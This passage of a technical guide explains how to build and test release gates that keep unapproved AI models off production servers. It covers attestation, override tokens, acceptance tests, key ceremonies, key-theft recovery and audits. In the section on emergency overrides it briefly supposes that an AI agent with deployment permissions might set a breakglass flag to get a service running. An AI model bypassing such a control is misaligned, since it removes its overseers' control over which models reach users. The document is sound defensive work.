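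Disabling a model's key also doesn't stop a model that is already running. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, disabling the key makes decryption fail when the service next starts. To withdraw the model covered by approval 118, the company has to disable the model's key and then restart every server that has the model in memory.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load a model. If the company loads new models for one hour each working day, an intruder has far less time to request a key. But a server that crashes at night would have to wait to reload its model until morning or until someone brings the service online.

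### Moving the check to the user's device

In all of these designs, users trust the company to send their requests to the right servers. Apple moved part of that decision to the device. When an iPhone uses Private Cloud Compute, it encrypts the request with a key, then encrypts that key separately for each of a small group of servers whose attestations match software in a public, append-only log. A load balancer can send the request to any machine, but a machine running unlisted software can't read it.

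Apple also left out remote shells and debugging tools, so its staff cannot log in and start another program. A server can run only code that Apple has signed for it, and nobody can add to that code while the server runs. These measures close the direct-access route in the inventory.

The log makes a secret software change detectable, but not always quickly. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if an update replaced it. Devices may therefore trust software for weeks before outside researchers can inspect it. A company that copied this design to control model releases would also have to put each model's root digest in the log and have the client check it.

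In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google's servers with NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps a ledger of the hardware in use and requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data if compromised. Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. At the time, Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

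*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examined the software on Apple's devices and found that it does use the published protocol, including the validation of servers' attestation. However, Apple's servers accepted "one-time" tokens between two and five times, and they skipped a signature check on another token, even though the check appears in Apple's published source code. These tokens control who may use the service, not which model it runs, and an outsider still needed a valid one-time token to get in. Publishing a release gate's code likewise doesn't prove that its checks are switched on.

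Client-side checking suits a company that makes both the device and the service. The example company's customers may use an ordinary web browser, which does not perform this check, so the company would have to persuade them to install a program that does. It would also have to protect that program's updates, since anyone who could change them could add an unapproved server to the accepted list.

### Tests for alternate exits

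Das (2026), in *Beyond Attestation*, proposes four tests that help to find routes around a control. The document is an Internet-Draft, one individual's work in progress, and it defines no protocol. It also concerns a different problem, the release of sensitive information about a model, such as the detailed probabilities behind its answers. The tests nevertheless translate well to deployment:

| Das's test for model information | The same test for a release gate |
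|---|---|
| Can it leave through another route, such as a debugging interface or a second GPU? | Can a model answer users from a machine without a gate? |
| Does the counter control releases or only record them? | Does the gate block unapproved models or only log them? |
| Does the exit itself enforce the decision? | Does the load balancer refuse a server without a certificate? |
| Can someone reuse an old permission, or restore it by rollback? | Does the gate still refuse approval 112 after somebody restores the disk? |

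Das considers a control that fails any of these tests to be an ordinary policy check that can be bypassed. By this standard, Google's dry-run mode would fail the second test, and a gate that checks only at promotion would fail the third.

Das separates computing an output from being allowed to release it. In one example, a business partner may obtain up to 100 detailed outputs. The model may compute a 101st, but that output stays in the protected environment. Similarly, researchers at the example company may run an unapproved model as long as its answers can't reach the public. The final check therefore belongs at the load balancer, the last point the company controls, and the network should block every other connection from model servers to users.

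Das warns that a software gateway alone cannot show that no other exit exists, because exits may bypass the software. A company that relies on its load balancer should claim only that it controls the routes it has found and blocked.

### Emergency overrides

At some point a service will fail when too few approvers are available, or the gate will break. If staff have no authorised way to restore the service, they will probably improvise one, and that route may stay open afterwards.

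Google lets developers override Binary Authorization with an emergency flag, which also works when a fault in the check would block a deployment. The developer must give a reason. The system logs the job with a snapshot of its code, then notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check also looks for jobs that developers deployed this way.

Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar "breakglass" flag for customers who run their own clusters. Setting it in the deployment settings lets a container start even if its image violates the policy, and the audit log records its use. Unless the company restricts who can set the flag, anyone who can write a deployment can override the gate. That includes an AI agent with deployment permissions, which might set the flag because its task is to get the service running.

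The example company should use a separate signing key for overrides and keep it away from the deployment pipeline. Two approvers might be enough to use it, because the resulting token would have a much narrower scope:

- It lasts four hours, after which the server must have a normal approval or return to its previous model.
- It permits only models that the company has approved before and has not withdrawn.
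- It triggers an alarm to all five approvers and to a security team outside the pipeline.
- Someone who did not sign it reviews it on the next working day.

The override should replace only the missing approver. The gate still verifies the digest, environment, number and state, so nobody can reuse the override token next month. The servers must also enforce the four-hour limit on a model that is already running.

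Regular use of the override suggests that the normal route is too slow. If each approver is absent 10% of the time, as assumed earlier, a quorum of three is unavailable for about 0.9% of releases, or roughly two out of 240 a year. Absence therefore does not explain weekly use of the override, and the company should find the cause.

Apple decided against privileged access to running servers, even during severe outages. It argues that companies can design good rules for who gets such access but can hardly limit what a person does with it. An administrator who backs up data during an outage may copy private information by accident. The drawback of Apple's policy is that staff can't log in to repair a server. A release gate can be less strict, with an emergency token for loading an approved model but no emergency login that would let staff start any program they choose.

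### Refusing models when a check fails

If the gate allows every model while it is unreachable, an attacker can bypass it by cutting its connection. Refusing every model prevents this, but then a fault in one small service can stop the whole product. The design in NVIDIA's guide uses refusal, so the model does not start when the key service is down.

Refusal causes less disruption if it applies only to the action that needs the missing check. Das likewise argues that one failed authorisation should not stop unrelated requests. The company can treat an outage of the key service like a missing hourly statement of the latest approval, refusing new models but letting current ones run for a while. A server that restarts during the outage is a harder case because it needs the key to its current model again.

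The size of that problem depends on how many servers restart during an outage. If each of the 40 servers restarts about once a month at random, an average of 0.3 restarts would occur during a six-hour outage, and losing one server removes only 2.5% of capacity. But a power cut restarts all 40 at once, so the company needs a second key service at another site, with its own power and network connection. Storing the key on each server's disk would also get the servers running again, but anyone who took a disk could then decrypt the weights.

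If the evidence shows an altered gate or the approvers have withdrawn a model, the company should accept the interruption and stop serving from that machine, even when the hardware is working. Losing contact with the verifier for one minute is much weaker evidence of an attack.

Staff need to tell these cases apart quickly. NVIDIA's guide requires error messages that identify the key, the policy version and the reason for a denial. If the only message is "model failed to load", an engineer under pressure may conclude that the gate is broken and look for a way to switch it off.

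### What AI developers have published

Apple gives the most concrete account of a system in use. It has published the design and promised to release the software images, and Dittmar and colleagues tested part of the system. But the approvals mainly protect users' privacy by controlling the software on the servers, and Apple does not explain in its descriptions how it decides that a new model is ready.

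Google's account covers production software in general. Google makes an exception for the iterative development of machine-learning code, where it considers human review before each deployment impractical. It says it has "alternative controls" for this work but does not describe them, so its account contains little about how it controls model releases.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain how a developer could protect weights with attestation and key release, but they don't say which of these measures Anthropic uses. NVIDIA, a supplier, writes for companies that want to build such a system. None of these four accounts describes a server that requires a signed, single-use approval for one named model before it loads the weights. They support the individual parts of the design but don't show how the complete gate performs in production.

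## Testing and operating the gate

A broken check can go unnoticed in ordinary use, as the rollback flaw in go-tuf showed. So the company has to attack its own gate before first use and after any change to the gate's software, firmware or keys.

### An acceptance test

The tests below belong on a spare server with the same gate software but its own signing keys and counter.

| Action | Expected result | What a wrong result reveals |
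|---|---|---|
| Change one byte of the weights | The gate refuses the release and names the file | The gate doesn't hash that file, or hashes one copy and loads another |
| Swap the chat template for another release's | The gate refuses, although the weights are the same | The manifest omits the template |
| Resend the token for approval 118 | The gate refuses, because it now expects 119 | The gate doesn't save the number and state when it accepts a token |
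| Present a token for the research environment | The gate refuses | The gate reads the environment from the token instead of its own settings |
| Restore the disk snapshot from before approval 118 | The gate loads nothing until it has caught up | The counter is on the disk, or in a virtual TPM that the snapshot includes |
| Cut the power after the gate records 118 but before it loads the model | After the restart, the gate loads the model from its receipt and refuses the token | The gate loads first and records later, or the disk reports writes it has not saved |
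| Set the clock back two days and present an unused approval that expired yesterday | The gate refuses and raises an alarm | The gate relies on the server's clock alone |
| Revoke a working key, then present a new token signed with it | The gate refuses | The gate still has an old list of permitted signers |
| Start the server with last year's boot loader | The verifier rejects the server and the load balancer sends it no requests | An old reference value is still listed, or the load balancer ignores the verifier |
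| Make the gate unreachable | No new model loads, and the current one runs on for a fixed time | The loader treats silence as permission |
| Use the emergency override for an earlier approved model, then for a withdrawn one | The first loads for four hours and alerts all five approvers; the gate refuses the second | The override skips other checks, or the alarm reaches nobody |

Each test should change only one thing. A research token normally has a different key, number and state as well as a different environment, so a gate that ignores the environment might still refuse it. To test the environment check, the tester has to make a token that is correct except for its environment and confirm that the gate reports the environment as the reason for refusal.

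In the clock test, the state chain doesn't help because nobody has used the approval yet. The gate needs a time that the server's administrator cannot set. The signing service can include that time in its signed reply to the gate's nonce.

The spare server cannot show whether the 40 production servers received the revocation. The verifier can check that separately, because the production servers' host attestation covers the list of permitted signers.

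The company also needs tests in which the gate should approve the release, because a gate that refuses everything would pass most of the tests in the table. In four of the 14 cases in Dhekne's tests of changed libraries, the correct result was likewise no warning.

### Attacks that should succeed

The eight cases that showed Modelstamp's limits include attacks that Dhekne expected the software to accept. The table also gives the reason for each result.

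| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the model file only | Rejected | The file no longer matches its recorded digest |
| Edit the digest in an unsigned record | Rejected | The digest no longer matches the file |
| Replace a signed pair with an unsigned one | Rejected | The verifier requires a signature |
| Replace a signed pair, using an unknown key | Rejected | The authentication code is invalid |
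| Replace an unsigned model and its record together | Accepted | The new pair is consistent |
| Edit descriptive details in an unsigned record | Accepted | Nothing authenticates those details |
| Replace a signed pair, using the trusted shared key | Accepted | Anyone with the key can compute a valid code |
| Present an older signed pair | Accepted | The code doesn't depend on the date or version |

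The last two acceptances were expected, since an HMAC tag does not identify the key holder or the date. To reject the old pair, Modelstamp would need one of the additions Dhekne lists: a trusted record of versions, a counter that only rises, timestamps from a trusted authority, or an outside transparency log. If Modelstamp had rejected the old pair, the test or the description of the software would have been wrong.

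The evidence is narrow because the same project produced both the software and the tests, and the tests used simple Python objects instead of real models. Dhekne recommends that outsiders design further attacks.

A company's test plan should also include attacks that its gate does not claim to stop. Three approvers could sign a test model with a harmless planted backdoor, and the gate should admit it. An engineer could run an unencrypted copy of test weights on a laptop outside the company's network, and this should succeed. Next to each result, the plan should name who is responsible for that risk, such as the evaluators for backdoors. Otherwise a manager who sees a page of passed tests may assume that the gate stops every attack. An unexpected refusal also needs an explanation, because the test may never have reached the gate.

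### Claims that a test can refute

"No server accepts the same token twice" is a better basis for a test than "The gate is secure", because one accepted duplicate would refute it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) builds a development method on claims that a single result can refute. Developers write automated tests for each new feature before building it, and the feature ships only if it passes those tests and all earlier ones.

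Soni also requires evidence that a test can fail. For each automatically checked claim, the developers deliberately break a version of the system, and the checker has to find the fault. The example company could remove the hardware-counter comparison from a copy of its gate and repeat the snapshot test, which should now fail if it was testing the counter.

Soni applied the method to Antahkarana, an open-source program that runs AI agents and requires a single-use token for every action. A checker examined all 291 states that a small model of this mechanism can reach and found none in which an action went ahead without a token. It also caught three broken versions, exposing an action without a token in four steps, a reused token in five, and an agent that kept acting after a stop command in eight. The full test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests over six further releases, and Soni reports that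 the original safety rules held throughout.

This is good support for the method but weak evidence that Antahkarana is safe. The 291 states belong to a simplified model, which leaves out the learned component that scores each action's risk. Soni checked the model against a million synthetic records of the program's behaviour, which gives some assurance, but not proof, that the model matches the code. The results table lists six rules as checked, but the text describes exhaustive checks of only three. Soni, the paper's only author, calls the results "self-graded", and neither the planned trial in production nor the open challenge to outside attackers was complete.

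A release gate's record-keeping is small enough to check in this way. If the disk record, the hardware counter and the running model can each be at 117 or 118, there are eight combinations. A program can try accepting, crashing, restoring and restarting in every order. If the counter comparison is removed, the program should quickly find the failure, in which the gate accepts 118, the disk is restored, and 118 is presented again. The program would not find faults in the disk itself, so the company still needs the power-cut test.

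### Key ceremonies

Once the gate is in use, its keys need regular attention. A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed session in which staff create or use an important key. For the company's offline root key, it might proceed as follows:

1. Three custodians and a witness from outside the signing team take the module from its safe and check its serial number and seals.
2. They generate the key inside the module and read back its attributes, which should permit signing and forbid export.
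3. Each person computes the digest of the public key on a separate computer and writes it down.
4. They sign a test message and verify the signature on another machine.
5. The root signs a certificate for the working key.
6. Everyone signs the minutes, which state how many signatures the module made.

The test in step 4 is also worth repeating later. NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) lists performing the key's normal operation as one way to check that a stored key is intact, and advises checking every stored copy periodically. A company that never tests its spare module may not find out that it is faulty until the main one fails.

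The script also needs a plan for custodians who cannot travel. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, had to let people attend its ceremonies remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Replacing keys and reference measurements

ICANN's latest key replacement shows how to change a key that many machines already trust. The key is the root of DNSSEC, the system that signs domain-name records, and ICANN needed a new one because it had bought new hardware security modules. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, had to observe the new key for 30 days before trusting it. This wait gives the owner time to notice a key that an attacker has introduced.

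During the changeover, ICANN keeps both keys valid to give operators time to update. According to slides from DNS-OARC, a group of DNS operators, the old key first signs a list containing its successor and is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their status had adopted the new key. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, says ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned but that it was examining reports of some affected systems.

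The company has only 40 servers, so it can wait until all of them have confirmed a new root key before using it. If it switched when 95% had confirmed, the other two would reject every new approval. Working keys are easier to change because the servers already trust the root that certifies them. If tokens last a day, the company should stop signing with the old key at least a day before its certificate expires, so that the last token can still be used. It also has to archive expired certificates for servers that need to catch up on old approvals. Servers should accept both the old and new keys only during routine changes, because a thief can use a stolen key for as long as servers accept it.

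During a staged firmware update, the old and new reference measurements need to overlap, as described earlier. After the company removes an old measurement, it should repeat the boot-loader test with the version it has retired.

### Comparing three records

Every hour, a monitoring program can compare the signatures made by the module, the approvals accepted by the gates and the digests of the models running on the servers. Different administrators should control the three records. Let *S* be the set of signed approvals, *A* the set of accepted ones and *R* the set of running digests. Then the program checks that:

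*A* ⊆ *S*

*R* ⊆ digests(*A*)

Every accepted approval must have a signature, and every running model must have an accepted approval. The program must compare individual entries rather than totals, because one forged approval and one lost approval would leave the totals equal. It also checks that each server is running the model it should be running now, since a withdrawn model still has an old approval in *A*.

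Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday the module's log shows 118 signatures, the gates have accepted 117 approvals, and server 23 reports a digest that isn't on any list.

| Discrepancy | Harmless explanation | Harmful explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signature without an accepted approval | A token awaiting its start time, or a test signature from a ceremony | Someone is withholding a token, or used the module without permission | Compare the signed message's hash with the signing service's tokens and the ceremony minutes |
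| An unlisted digest on one server | A damaged file, an optimised copy or a hashing error | Someone loaded an unapproved model | Hash a copy of the files on another machine and look for a matching approval |

The two discrepancies may also have the same cause. If server 23's digest matches the one in a genuine approval 118, the server has probably accepted the approval and its receipt is late. If the extra signature does not match any token the signing service wrote, somebody may have obtained a forged approval 118, used it on server 23 and suppressed the receipt.

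The load balancer should stop sending requests to server 23 even before anyone knows which explanation is right. Staff should isolate the server but leave it switched on, because a restart would erase evidence in its memory.

An accepted approval with no signature in the module's log would be more alarming, because it suggests that someone has copied the key. The comparison also depends on host attestation, since an altered server can report a false digest.

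### The first day after a suspected theft

Suppose the extra signature matches no known token, and the module's log dates it to 08:10 that morning. Login records show that an intruder first reached the signing service at 22:00 on Sunday. The intruder may have used the module's session without obtaining the key, but the company should treat the key as stolen.

OpenAI made the same choice in 2026. On 31 March, an automated job for signing its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a common software library. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attacker had probably not obtained the signing certificate, but treated it as compromised and replaced it.

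**09:00 to 10:00.** The service that issues the hourly statements sends all 40 gates a signed order to accept no new approvals, while their current models keep running. The key for these statements is separate from the stolen one. Staff disable the signing service's login to the module and copy the logs to a system that the intruder has not reached.

OpenAI also blocked new uses of its certificate first. It worked with Apple to stop further notarizations, the approvals an application needs before a Mac will open it by default. It delayed full revocation until 8 May because revoking the certificate could have stopped users from opening genuine older applications. The example company controls all its servers, so it has no reason to wait a month.

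**10:00 to 12:00.** The investigators identify the last approval they can trust. This is approval 117, which dates from Friday at 10:00, well before the intrusion, and appears in both the approvers' own records and the transparency log. They write down its number, its root digest and the state that followed, *s*<sub>118</sub>. If the intrusion might have begun earlier, they have to choose an earlier approval.

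**12:00 to 15:00.** Three custodians bring out the offline root and create a new working key in a clean module. They use the root to sign the new certificate, a revocation of the old key and a recovery record that names approval 117. The signing service also needs rebuilding, or the intruder could use the new key as they did the old one. Each server must pass a fresh host attestation before it accepts the recovery record.

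**15:00 to 18:00.** The approvers examine the model running on the other 39 servers. They recompute its root digest outside the pipeline, compare it with the evaluators' report and sign a genuine approval 118 with the new key. Server 23 has to be rebuilt. The forged approval has already raised its hardware counter, so the approvers also sign a record of the new difference between its counter and the approval number.

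That evening and the next day, the company examines what it released. Server 23 may have answered about one request in 40 for 50 minutes, and the company can identify the affected users from the load balancer's records. Evaluators test the unapproved model to find out what it might have told those users. Investigators check every other signature made since Sunday evening and look for other systems that accepted the stolen key. OpenAI similarly reviewed all the notarizations made with its old certificate and found no unexpected ones.

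Recovery is incomplete until the thief's original route is closed. On 13 May, five days after the planned revocation, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) disclosed a second exposure. Malware had reached two employees' devices and stolen some credentials from code repositories, which also held signing certificates. OpenAI had been introducing stronger controls since the first incident, but these devices did not have them yet. OpenAI had to replace its certificates again, this time for several platforms.

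### Why the stolen key's timestamps are no help

The company can't safely keep every approval dated before Sunday at 22:00 and reject the rest, because the thief can sign a token with any date. A token created on Monday can contain "Friday, 10:00", and its signature verifies exactly like one made on Friday. A draft of NIST's *SP 800-102* (2008) warns that a signing time inside a message gives no assurance unless the verifier can trust its accuracy.

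The time has to come from someone who does not hold the stolen key. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) describes an independent authority that receives a digest of a signature soon after the signer makes it, adds the time and signs both. A verifier later checks that this time falls within the certificate's validity period and before any revocation. Pinkas also recognises a time recorded in a trusted third party's secure audit trail, and a transparency log with independent witnesses can serve as that trail.

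The usual comparison with the revocation time is too lenient here. The company revoked the key on Monday afternoon, but the thief could have obtained a genuine timestamp at any time since Sunday evening. The company should accept an old approval only if:

*t*<sub>stamp</sub> < *t*<sub>earliest possible theft</sub>

Adams advises that if a thief also takes the timestamp authority's key, none of that authority's timestamps can be trusted on their own. A full record of the timestamps it issued, or a second timestamp from another authority, may still distinguish genuine timestamps from backdated ones.

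### What an outside auditor can check

An auditor can establish a lot from copies of the company's records, as long as the signed log roots come from independent witnesses. To answer other questions, the auditor needs access to the working system.

| From records | With live access |
|---|---|
| Whether each approval has valid signatures from three approvers | Whether the approvers examine what they sign |
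| Whether the state chain is complete and in order | Whether a gate refuses an old token |
| Whether each test report names the model that the company approved | Whether repeating a test gives a similar score |
| Whether stored quotes match the reference values | Whether every server can answer a fresh nonce |
| Whether the ceremony minutes agree with the module's log | Whether the seals are intact and the custodians follow the script |
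| Whether each listed server ran an approved model | Whether unlisted machines also answer users |

An auditor can seldom rule out unrecorded activity from the records alone. For example, a machine missing from every list leaves no gap in the state chain, so the auditor has to trace network traffic from the load balancer and look for other public addresses.

ICANN hires outside auditors to check how it manages its root key. ICANN (2024) announced that the accounting firm RSM had found no exceptions for the 12 months to 30 November 2023, the fourteenth such result in a row. The audit used the SOC 3 format, a short public report that gives the auditor's opinion but not the details of each test. A customer who wants to know whether a release gate refused a restored snapshot would need a more detailed report.

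The auditor should also choose which servers to test, without warning. If one of the 40 servers has an altered gate, a random sample of ten has only a 25% chance of including it. Sending all 40 a fresh nonce takes little extra work, so the auditor can check every server's attestation and run slower tests, such as cutting the power, on only a few.
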